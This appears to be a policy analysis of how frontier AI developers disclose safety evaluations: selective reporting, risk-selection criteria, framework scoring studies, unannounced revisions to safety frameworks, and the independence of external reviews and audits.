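Comparing developers' newer reports with their older ones is more revealing. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025, though developers had already shown that they could report these costs. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its newest release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined similarly. The average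 score for bias did rise from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025, but the later figure covers only 11 models.

Ten interviews with people involved in developing models or governing the organisations that do so suggest some reasons for leaving results out. One interviewee said of bias that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies don't want to look bad over the environment, "so they just don't report anything". The interviewee who discussed bias also said that companies often run these tests only if they help sell the product or if regulation requires them. So developers may be keeping some results private and may never have run the tests needed to produce others. Some gaps have more innocent causes, such as the lack of good methods for measuring privacy.

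The interviewees were few and anonymous, and none of the seven subjects is a catastrophic risk like those in safety frameworks. The study also measured how much detail developers gave, not how good their tests were. But it shows developers dropping subjects they used to cover, and some insiders admitting that reputation plays a part.

Developers also change which ability tests they publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Dropping MMLU is reasonable because several leading models score above 90 and it no longer separates them. But Indian models get their strongest results on these two tests, so dropping them also removes a comparison that might have made competitors look good. The study cautions that a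 developer may omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. With a one-sentence explanation, readers would know which reason the developer claims.

Researchers who study benchmarks sometimes give clearer reasons for their selections than developers do. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) aimed to check the tests that developers treat as important. It took every benchmark from the main results tables of five release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and kept the ones that appeared in at least two of the reports. Anyone can apply that rule and get the same list. However, it assumes that developers choose benchmarks independently, and a developer may copy the ones its rivals have made famous.

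A developer can also mislead readers by combining results from different models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, each reported score could be accurate even though no single model achieved them all.

Complaints about selective reporting are much more common than measurements of it. *GardenBench* (2026), for instance, relies on two earlier papers for its claim that providers often publish their evaluations selectively. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested the idea by estimating models' abilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that leading developers report and once from ten that they don't. If developers had trained their models for the reported benchmarks or published only flattering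 scores, the models should have looked better on those nine. The analysis found no statistically significant evidence of this.

That result counts against the view that developers' published scores are generally badly inflated. It is weaker evidence about whether developers hide unfavorable scores. The analysis classed a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had published even one score on it, so a developer could hide a poor score on that benchmark without changing its classification. The analysis also concerned tests of ability, on which developers want high scores. On a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, a low score is reassuring, and often only the developer has the results.

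### How Anthropic and OpenAI explain their choices

Anthropic promises in its policy that each risk report will give its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, and it did so in an appendix to the February 2026 report. It gives priority to dangers that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and to those where AI clearly adds to the risk from other causes. It then gives less weight to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless AI is likely to change that. It also considers whether work on one danger would help with others, and whether early warning would be hard to get.

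Anthropic says that it sometimes makes rough estimates of the expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. It also mentions subjects it studies elsewhere, including child safety, jobs and cyberattacks. But it doesn't apply each criterion to the dangers it left out, so readers can't see which criteria each one failed to meet.

Cyberattacks are the most debatable omission. thezvi thought it odd that the August report left them out of its core threats, though he understood the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own.

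OpenAI does include them. In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the three "Tracked Categories", which the company watches most closely, are biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A danger must meet five criteria to qualify:

1. There is a plausible route by which advanced AI could lead to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.
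3. The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

The two companies may disagree about cyberattacks because they define the harm differently. A cyberattack could plausibly do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy addresses existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, which is a higher bar. Both definitions are defensible, and readers can see how the choice affects the list because both companies published theirs.

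OpenAI's second criterion, that a danger must be measurable, is harder to defend. A company can't enforce a threshold it has no way to measure, but a danger may be real before anyone knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts some dangers that miss the criteria, including a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, into "Research Categories", which it promises to study further. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi strongly objected to this demotion because he thought AI autonomy was developing quickly. He had a specific judgement to dispute because OpenAI had published its criteria.

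Readers can also overlook a danger because it is covered in another document. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would deal with it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, written with legal requirements in mind, which covers "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its list of dangers may soon change again.

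Meta may have explained its choice of dangers before OpenAI did, since OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly informing its five criteria.

Anthropic and OpenAI explain roughly what their thresholds are for. OpenAI pairs each one with the harm it expects a model at that level to make possible. Anthropic intends its threshold for automated research partly to catch progress that seems likely to keep accelerating, but it doesn't explain alongside the definition why it chose a doubling of the pace rather than, say, a 50% increase.

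Developers also explain why they test some fields before others. Anthropic tests AI research before research in energy or robotics because AI is probably stronger there, the ability is easier to assess, and faster AI progress could lead to the other dangers. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the same tests to judge chemical abilities. It might therefore miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry.

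Neither explanation covers individual tests. Anthropic promises to include evaluations of each model and their results in its risk reports, but it does not promise to include every evaluation it ran.

### A selection statement

Some objections to publishing everything are reasonable. A full list of biological tests might show an attacker which steps towards a weapon the developer worries about, and gaps in the list might show which steps nobody checks. If the developer published the questions in advance, models could also learn the answers in training.

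An attacker learns very little from the number of tests, so the developer can publish that number and show the details to an independent body, as Reed and colleagues suggest for sensitive information. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of its test plan, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. A reviewer who is later shown the plan can use the code to confirm that it hasn't changed.

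Trade secrets are a problem mainly for internal measures, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research. Naming a standard test reveals little about how a company trains its models. When a result is secret, the developer can often still say whether it made the risk look higher or lower. Anthropic already labels its redactions. In the February report, it marked an entire appendix as withheld for public safety and part of a footnote as removed to protect intellectual property.

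A complete list could also overwhelm readers, and the August report is already 186 pages long. The developer can put the totals on the first page and the full list in an appendix for specialists. Writing "passed three of ten tests" instead of "passed three tests" adds only two words.

A selection statement that meets these objections might read:

- Literature: We searched [databases] on [date] using [terms], found [number] relevant publications and cite [number]. The strongest evidence we found against our conclusion is [source].
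- Dangers: We considered [list] and assessed [list]. We left out [danger] because [reason]. [Other document] covers it.
- Tests: On [date], before testing began, we gave [independent body] a plan listing [number] tests. We ran [number] of them, dropped [number] and added [number], for the reasons in the appendix.
- Results: Of the [number] tests we ran, [number] gave a result that raised concern. The scores come from [model version], and each is the [best / average / only] result of [number] runs. We withhold [number] results for [reasons], of which [number] made the risk look higher. [Independent body] has seen them and confirms these totals.

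The developer would also have to define what counts as a test. An engineer who casually tries a few prompts hasn't really run one, but if only official runs count, staff could run every test informally first and make official only the ones that went well. A workable rule might count every run that produced a recorded score on the released model or on any earlier version the developer considered releasing. Staff could still get around that rule by not recording scores, and only a reviewer who could search the logs and question staff would have much chance of finding out.

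## What outsiders can measure from the published text

Outsiders can closely read the documents a developer publishes, though they can't search its logs. Some studies have scored the text against a list of good practices. Another compared successive versions of the safety frameworks to see how much a developer changes without mentioning it.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks that twelve developers had in place in October 2025. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally:

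- Risk identification: which dangers the developer looks for, and whether it has worked out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the developer will accept, and which measurements would show that it had reached that limit.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards, and the checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits.

A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A subject that the developer barely mentions gets 10%, and a decent treatment with important gaps gets 50%. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Criteria have different weights within a group, but the overall score is a plain average of the group scores, so Anthropic's group scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 give it 34.

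| Developer | Identification (%) | Analysis and evaluation (%) | Treatment (%) | Governance (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Median of all twelve | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

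Cohere came last with 8%. These figures are from the 2026 revised edition. In the original, the top score was 35% and the combined best was 52%.

The criteria describe an ideal borrowed from much older industries, so 34% isn't a failing score. A more practical benchmark is the 54% in the bottom row of the table, which a developer would score by copying the best existing text on every criterion. That is three times the median, but it may overstate what developers can easily achieve. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five in the table, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may publish ambitious promises more readily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

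None of the twelve developers states the greatest risk it will accept as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, and none commits to a process for finding kinds of danger that aren't already on its list.

### What the frameworks promise about outside checks

Outsiders could vet a developer's test plan beforehand or repeat the tests afterwards. No developer scored above 25% for vetting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 10%, and Meta and xAI scored 0%. For repeat testing, Anthropic scored 50%, OpenAI 25%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% each. Even the higher scores depend on outside involvement that the developer can decline.

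All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. In practice, METR needed OpenAI's approval for what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic cut nothing from the outside review of its August misalignment section.

The overall score is a poor measure of independence, because these three criteria hardly affect it. The promise not to interfere counts for just under 0.2% of the total, since it is 15% of a heading that makes up 10% of half of one group, and each group is a quarter of the total. Vetting and repeating the capability tests count for 0.75% each. A developer could go from zero to full marks on all three and gain less than two points. Other criteria on outside involvement carry more weight, such as the one on external auditors, at 2.5%. The scores and weights for every criterion are public, so readers can recalculate the total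 with their own weights.

### What the scores leave out

A framework score measures text, so a developer can score well without doing what its framework says. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Conversely, a developer with careful internal habits but a short public document would score badly.

Developers also get credit under the criteria for making a commitment, regardless of its quality. A developer gets credit for setting capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch anything, and for promising an audit even if it then picks a poor auditor.

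Scoring also takes judgement. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. They published their reasons for each score, with quotations, so a developer can dispute individual scores. A rater's choice of documents affects the results even more than how strictly it marks. Meta and Google DeepMind have almost the same score here, but AI Lab Watch, a rating that also considers research and model cards, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

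The raters have their own interests, which they partly declare. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The criteria come from an earlier paper by some of the same people, so the study can't be an independent test of whether those criteria are the right ones.

The scores also went out of date quickly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published new frameworks since October 2025, so of the five companies, only OpenAI's main framework is still the version that was scored.

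### A broader index of disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, from training data and computing power to the effects after release. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three years, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues think big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one.

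IBM's transparency score of 95 doesn't measure how it would handle a dangerous model, and IBM isn't among the twelve developers whose safety frameworks Stelling's team scored. A company can be transparent about its products but make weak commitments about severe risks, or the reverse.

According to the index, companies usually publish test results on both abilities and risks, but often describe the method in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release, and none adequately discloses how far a model's training data overlaps with the test questions.

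The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The measurement also changed, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became much more secretive. The 2025 edition had new questions and a different set of companies. Every company scored in 2024 had submitted its own report, and much of that year's rise came from information that companies first made public in those reports. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to prepare one.

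A company that stops answering a question it answered before is better evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

One of the index's authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper's declaration of this interest is reasonably useful because it gives the date, states that the team had finalised the scores before then, and names the colleague who reviewed his contributions.

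### Comparing one version with the next

Stelling's team gave only one score of 100% across all companies and criteria. It went to Anthropic for stating how often it would test its models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a six-month time limit and also required reassessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that accounts for both computing power and better training methods. Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in February 2026 but didn't mention this in its announcement, which gave the schedule for its new risk reports.

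Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions. For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, the study then went through the same steps:

1. List every commitment in the older version.
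2. Find the matching passage in the newer one, and note any commitments that are new.
3. Decide whether each difference is a material change, meaning that it alters what the commitment covers, when it applies, whom it binds, how strongly, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a result.
4. Ask whether someone who had read only the developer's own account of the revision would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

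The rules for the third step depend on small differences in wording. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" is a material change, because such a list guarantees that the named items are covered, but dropping one from a list introduced by "for example" is not. Changing "will" to "aim to", or "aim to" to "may", is also material.

The last step sorts material changes into three kinds, and each has a clear example:

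- Announced: in April 2026 Meta changed its response to a model at its high-risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog says exactly that.
- Partly announced: in September 2025 Google DeepMind took the number out of a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold had been progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and became progress accelerating from "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Readers learned that definitions had changed, but not that this one had become vaguer.
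- Silent: in 2023 OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In the 2025 version only an optional clause on outside evaluation remained, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentioned the difference.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify. It has two forms, because people can reasonably disagree about the partly announced changes:

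strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind made 27 material changes to its safety framework when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. It announced 14 of them, partly announced 10 and did not mention 3. The rate of unannounced changes is 0.48 (13 of 27) on the strict measure, which includes the partly announced changes, and 0.11 (3 of 27) on the lenient measure, which excludes them. Both rates are the lowest among the revisions that came with an account of the changes.

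| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
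| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| All eight, with Microsoft and Naver | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Across the eight revisions, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. So in roughly a third of cases, the developer told readers which part of the framework had changed but not how.

xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions, so there was nothing to compare the text with. Those revisions contained 88 material changes. In the latest, in June 2026, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a test called MASK and put a general description of acceptable risk in its place. Leaving xAI out flatters the overall figures. If its changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

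The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. If a developer describes a change to a whole section in one line, splitting that section into ten commitments can produce ten partly announced changes. Zhu recalculated the rates by section, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. This generous method lowered the strict rate to 49% of changed sections and the lenient rate to 20%.

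### Which changes go unannounced

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, including those in xAI's revisions, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text. Nine of the twelve revisions mostly weakened existing commitments.

The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so it doesn't show that frameworks got weaker overall, let alone 75% weaker. With additions included, weakenings are about 48% of all material changes. The coding rules also counted changes that went both ways as weakenings, but leaving those out only lowers the 75% to 70%. Every weakening counts equally, whatever its importance. Microsoft's change from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve counts the same as a company dropping a promise to pause.

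Developers were also less open about changes that weakened their commitments. On the strict reading, they left 70% of weakenings unannounced (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Google DeepMind's version 3.1 had a high overall disclosure rate, but the company announced eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings.

In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In the matching passage of version 2.0, a year later, it committed to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. Anthropic didn't mention this change in its account of the revision. Version 2.2 still included a conditional promise to pause training. Anthropic openly removed that promise in February 2026,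 and this removal drew the criticism, rather than the earlier change.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations for why changelogs omit weakenings more often than other changes. The first comes from Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which specialisation kept anyone from seeing the whole pattern of small departures from the rules. Changelog writers would similarly describe the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. This explains why there are gaps, but not why they fall more often on weakenings. The second explanation, which fits the numbers better, is that organisations maintain a formal structure for outsiders to see, and so talk about what they add to it and say less about what they loosen.

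The omissions still aren't evidence that anyone hid anything. The people who write changelogs may simply have championed the new measures and be pleased with them. The study uses only the published text, which doesn't show why somebody left a line out.

### How solid are the numbers?

Language models did much of the coding. A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments in the study using written rules. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45, which led to one change. The model coded the full set again in three fresh runs, and Zhu rechecked the 249 commitments on which any run differed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

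No human coded the documents independently of the author, who also wrote the rules, proposed the hypothesis and settled the disagreements. The models' agreement with one another shows that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, but not that a lawyer or a policy researcher would apply them the same way.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. The last two models agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00). They agreed less on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent (0.59 and 0.60), falling below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

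When Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because 84 changes moved from silent to partly announced, so the lenient figure is rough.

The evidence for a gap between weakenings and strengthenings is weaker than it looks. On the lenient reading the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings silent against 30% of strengthenings. Almost all of the difference therefore depends on how many changes count as partly announced, the category coders found hardest to judge. The statistical test behind the gap (p = 0.022) also treats every change as independent, though dozens of them may share one announcement written by the same few people. A cruder check avoids that problem by counting revisions instead of individual changes. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, and if direction made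 no difference, a result at least that skewed towards quiet weakenings would occur about 3.5% of the time. That is suggestive, but a few of those revisions contained only two or four strengthenings.

There is also a potential conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes Claude and Anthropic's revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes behind the main rates. Anthropic's results don't look suspiciously good, since one of its two strict rates is above the average and the other is below it. But a second coding by people, or by another company's model, would settle the matter more convincingly, and Zhu has released the documents and codes needed to do this.

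Nobody has calculated the same rate for, say, bank policies or hospital protocols, so we can't tell from the 64% whether AI developers are unusually quiet about their revisions.

### Redlines, changelogs and a duty to list changes

A changelog lists the changes that its writer noticed, thought important and was willing to mention. Software produces a redline by comparing the old and new files and marking every insertion and deletion in the new text, so no one chooses which changes to include.

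Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions. Zhu examined the one from version 3.0 to 3.1, which marked 15 passages. Six were editorial, such as the new version number, and the other nine made up five material changes. On the strict reading, someone who read only Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed two of the five. One of those two changed which internal models a risk report must cover.

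A redline marks every change but doesn't explain which ones matter, so readers have to work that out. In this case, Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the five changes in any text. A redline helps least when a developer rewrites the whole document, because nearly every line would be marked. Version 3.0 was such a rewrite, and it was one of the three revisions for which Anthropic published no redline.

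Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. One of them removed a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 left a smaller share of changes silent. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate had little to do with the length of the account. It fell somewhat as the number of separate items in the account rose, but eight cases are too few to establish a trend.

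Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, along with its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. Existing rules in California and the EU already call for developers to explain their revisions, but a sincere and thorough explanation can still leave out most of what changed. Each entry could be very short. The one for Google DeepMind's research threshold might read: "Removed the example of a doubling and the 2020–2024 baseline. Less specific than before." Even Anthropic's largest revision would have needed only 86 entries, which would have added a few pages to the 14,000 words the company had already written.

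Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy this duty automatically. That seems too generous, since a redline doesn't state the direction of a change, which the proposal requires. It works better to publish both, so that readers can see what the developer thinks it changed and use the redline to catch what it left out. Without a redline, a developer could keep an awkward change off the list by deciding that it wasn't material.

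These measurements require old versions to stay available, and some don't. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, and three known versions couldn't be found. Those three were earlier editions of a separate document in which Anthropic describes how it meets its legal duties. The current edition has a changelog going back to the first, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier editions.

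Developers have also replaced files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the edits were trivial, like a corrected surname, but in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a file of the same name in which two commitments had changed. The original covered models that "match or" exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, while the new file covered only those that exceed them. Two people could therefore have quoted version 1.1 accurately and disagreed about which models it applied to. Zhu's collection records a hash of every file, a short code that changes if the file's contents do, so that replacements can be detected. Developers could make their own changes traceable with little effort by printing the date and hash beside each version and leaving the old ones online.

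## Kinds of outside review and what makes it independent

A redline shows outsiders that a developer has changed a promise, but not whether it kept the old one. To find that out, an outsider has to see records the developer doesn't publish. Developers use the term "external review" for anything from a few days with a model to months inside the company. Readers who find the term in a system card should first ask which question the reviewers were trying to answer.

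### Five kinds of review

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored below the danger level on a biology test, and concludes that it can safely release the model. Outsiders could examine this in five ways:

- Model testing: can the model do what the developer says it can't? Outsiders rerun the biology test or try their own.
- Argument review: does the score support the conclusion? Outsiders check whether the test measures the right ability and whether the reasoning holds.
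- Compliance review: did the developer do what its safety framework says, such as running the test on schedule?
- Audit: are the developer's claims true, and are its practices good enough, across the whole company?
- Journal peer review: does the written account meet the standards of a scientific field?

Passing one of these reviews is weak evidence that a developer would pass the others. For example, a developer could pass a compliance review by running a test on schedule, even if the test is useless.

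The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of AI developers, covers the first two kinds and sorts them by what they do for the developer. In "confirmation", outsiders check the developer's own work, such as whether a hacking exercise tests real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. In "robustness" work, they choose their own methods and may try to break the safeguards. In "supplementation", they do work that the developer lacks the people or knowledge to do, such as work on classified subjects.

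Supplementation is useful, but it gives readers the least reason for trust because the outsiders help produce the developer's assessment instead of checking it. The other two functions can each miss problems. Outsiders who rerun a test can find mistakes in its code or scoring that a review of the design would not, but they can fail to notice that the test measures the wrong thing.

Compliance reviews vary in which records the reviewer may see, how much the public learns and whether the findings can affect a release. A light review might be a firm reading the paperwork once a year, while a demanding one might include staff interviews and a published list of breaches. Staff have more reason to follow a framework if they know someone will check, but the developer has to pay for the review, disclose sensitive information and risk embarrassment. Reviewers also need the framework's commitments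 to be specific enough that they can tell when one has been broken.

An audit is the broadest kind of outside review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, because a model can cause harm inside the company before its release.

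The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an audit's conclusions depend on the company's word. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 2, auditors see more unpublished material, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors would check continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

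The paper has several authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would gain from greater demand for outside evaluation. That doesn't make the levels less useful, since a reader can still use them to judge how much of any review depends on the developer having told the truth.

### What referees changed in DeepSeek's paper

Developers rarely send their documents to scientific journals. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, submitted a paper on its reasoning model R1, which it had released in January 2025. *Nature* published the paper that September after eight referees had reviewed it. *Nature*'s editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025) noted that none of the other most widely used language models had been through independent peer review.

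The referees asked for more information about R1's safety and wanted to know whether the model had seen benchmark questions in training. DeepSeek added a section on how it had evaluated safety, with comparisons to rival models, and pointed to results on benchmarks released after R1. It also described its training data more fully and toned down language that made the model sound human. When asked whether R1 had learned from the output of OpenAI's models, DeepSeek replied that it had not copied reasoning examples from those models.

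*Nature* published the referees' questions and the answers. But journal referees don't normally inspect a company's training records, so they had to take the reply about OpenAI largely on trust. They could at least test R1, because anyone can download it. Referees of a similar paper on an unreleased Claude or GPT model couldn't do that without the developer's help.

Peer review also came too late to affect the release of R1, which people had been using for about eight months by the time the paper appeared. It did improve the public record of the model.

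### Five conditions of independence

A reviewer can be outside the company and still depend on it. Five questions help readers to judge how much:

1. Selection: who picks the reviewers, and who can dismiss them?
2. Payment: who pays them, and do they have other business with the developer?
3. Access: what may they see, and who decides when they ask for more?
4. Publication: who can delay, cut or block their findings?
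5. Response: who has to answer the findings?

*Nature*'s review of R1 does well on most of these but is weaker on access. The journal's editors chose the referees, DeepSeek didn't pay them, and the company had to satisfy the editors to get the paper published.

Reviewers with inside access tend to be less free to publish what they find, because a developer that shares confidential information will want some say in what they write. Reviewers who work from public text can write what they like, but they have less information. For example, the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could freely criticise it for leaving out threat modelling, but they couldn't find out whether DeepMind had done any.

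The condition that developers respond to reviews is the easiest to overlook. When Claude Mythos 5 reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, the company called the model's criticisms fair and published the report anyway. A developer required to respond wouldn't have to accept every criticism. It could record why it accepted or rejected each one, as the medical standards ask guideline panels to do.

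### The auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies no longer control who audits them or how the auditor is paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

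The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams then repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

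Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in chimney gases), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was really over. The better audits also led factories to cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

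The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may explain much of the effect, because an auditor who invents a reading runs a serious risk of being caught if someone else may measure the same chimney the next week.

That part is difficult to copy for AI. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model, but no instrument can check whether a judgment such as "the risk is low" is correct. Gujarat also had many qualified auditors, which AI lacks. Still, developers could pay into a common fund and let another body assign reviewers from an approved list. Brundage and colleagues want something similar, with standard terms that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and research into payment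 methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

### Putting the conditions in writing

Readers can't apply the five conditions to a review unless someone reports the relevant facts. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report include a short account of who the auditors are, what they covered, how they worked, what access they had, what protected the process from interference, and how the result was reviewed. Most of the existing reports they examined left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest or their level of access to the model.

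The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions its members should work under. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. It will also report what access it asked for, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

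Such disclosures help readers interpret missing results. If an evaluator reports that the developer refused its request for a model's training records, readers won't assume that it reviewed the training and found no problems. Disclosure doesn't make a reviewer independent, though, just as declaring a conflict of interest doesn't manage it.

### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains detailed rules for a full external review of a risk report. These rules meet some of the five conditions better than others.

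Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust gained the power to approve reviewers in version 3.2, in April 2026. Because the trust doesn't run the business, its approval gives readers some protection against Anthropic choosing friendly reviewers. The trust is still part of Anthropic's governance, though.

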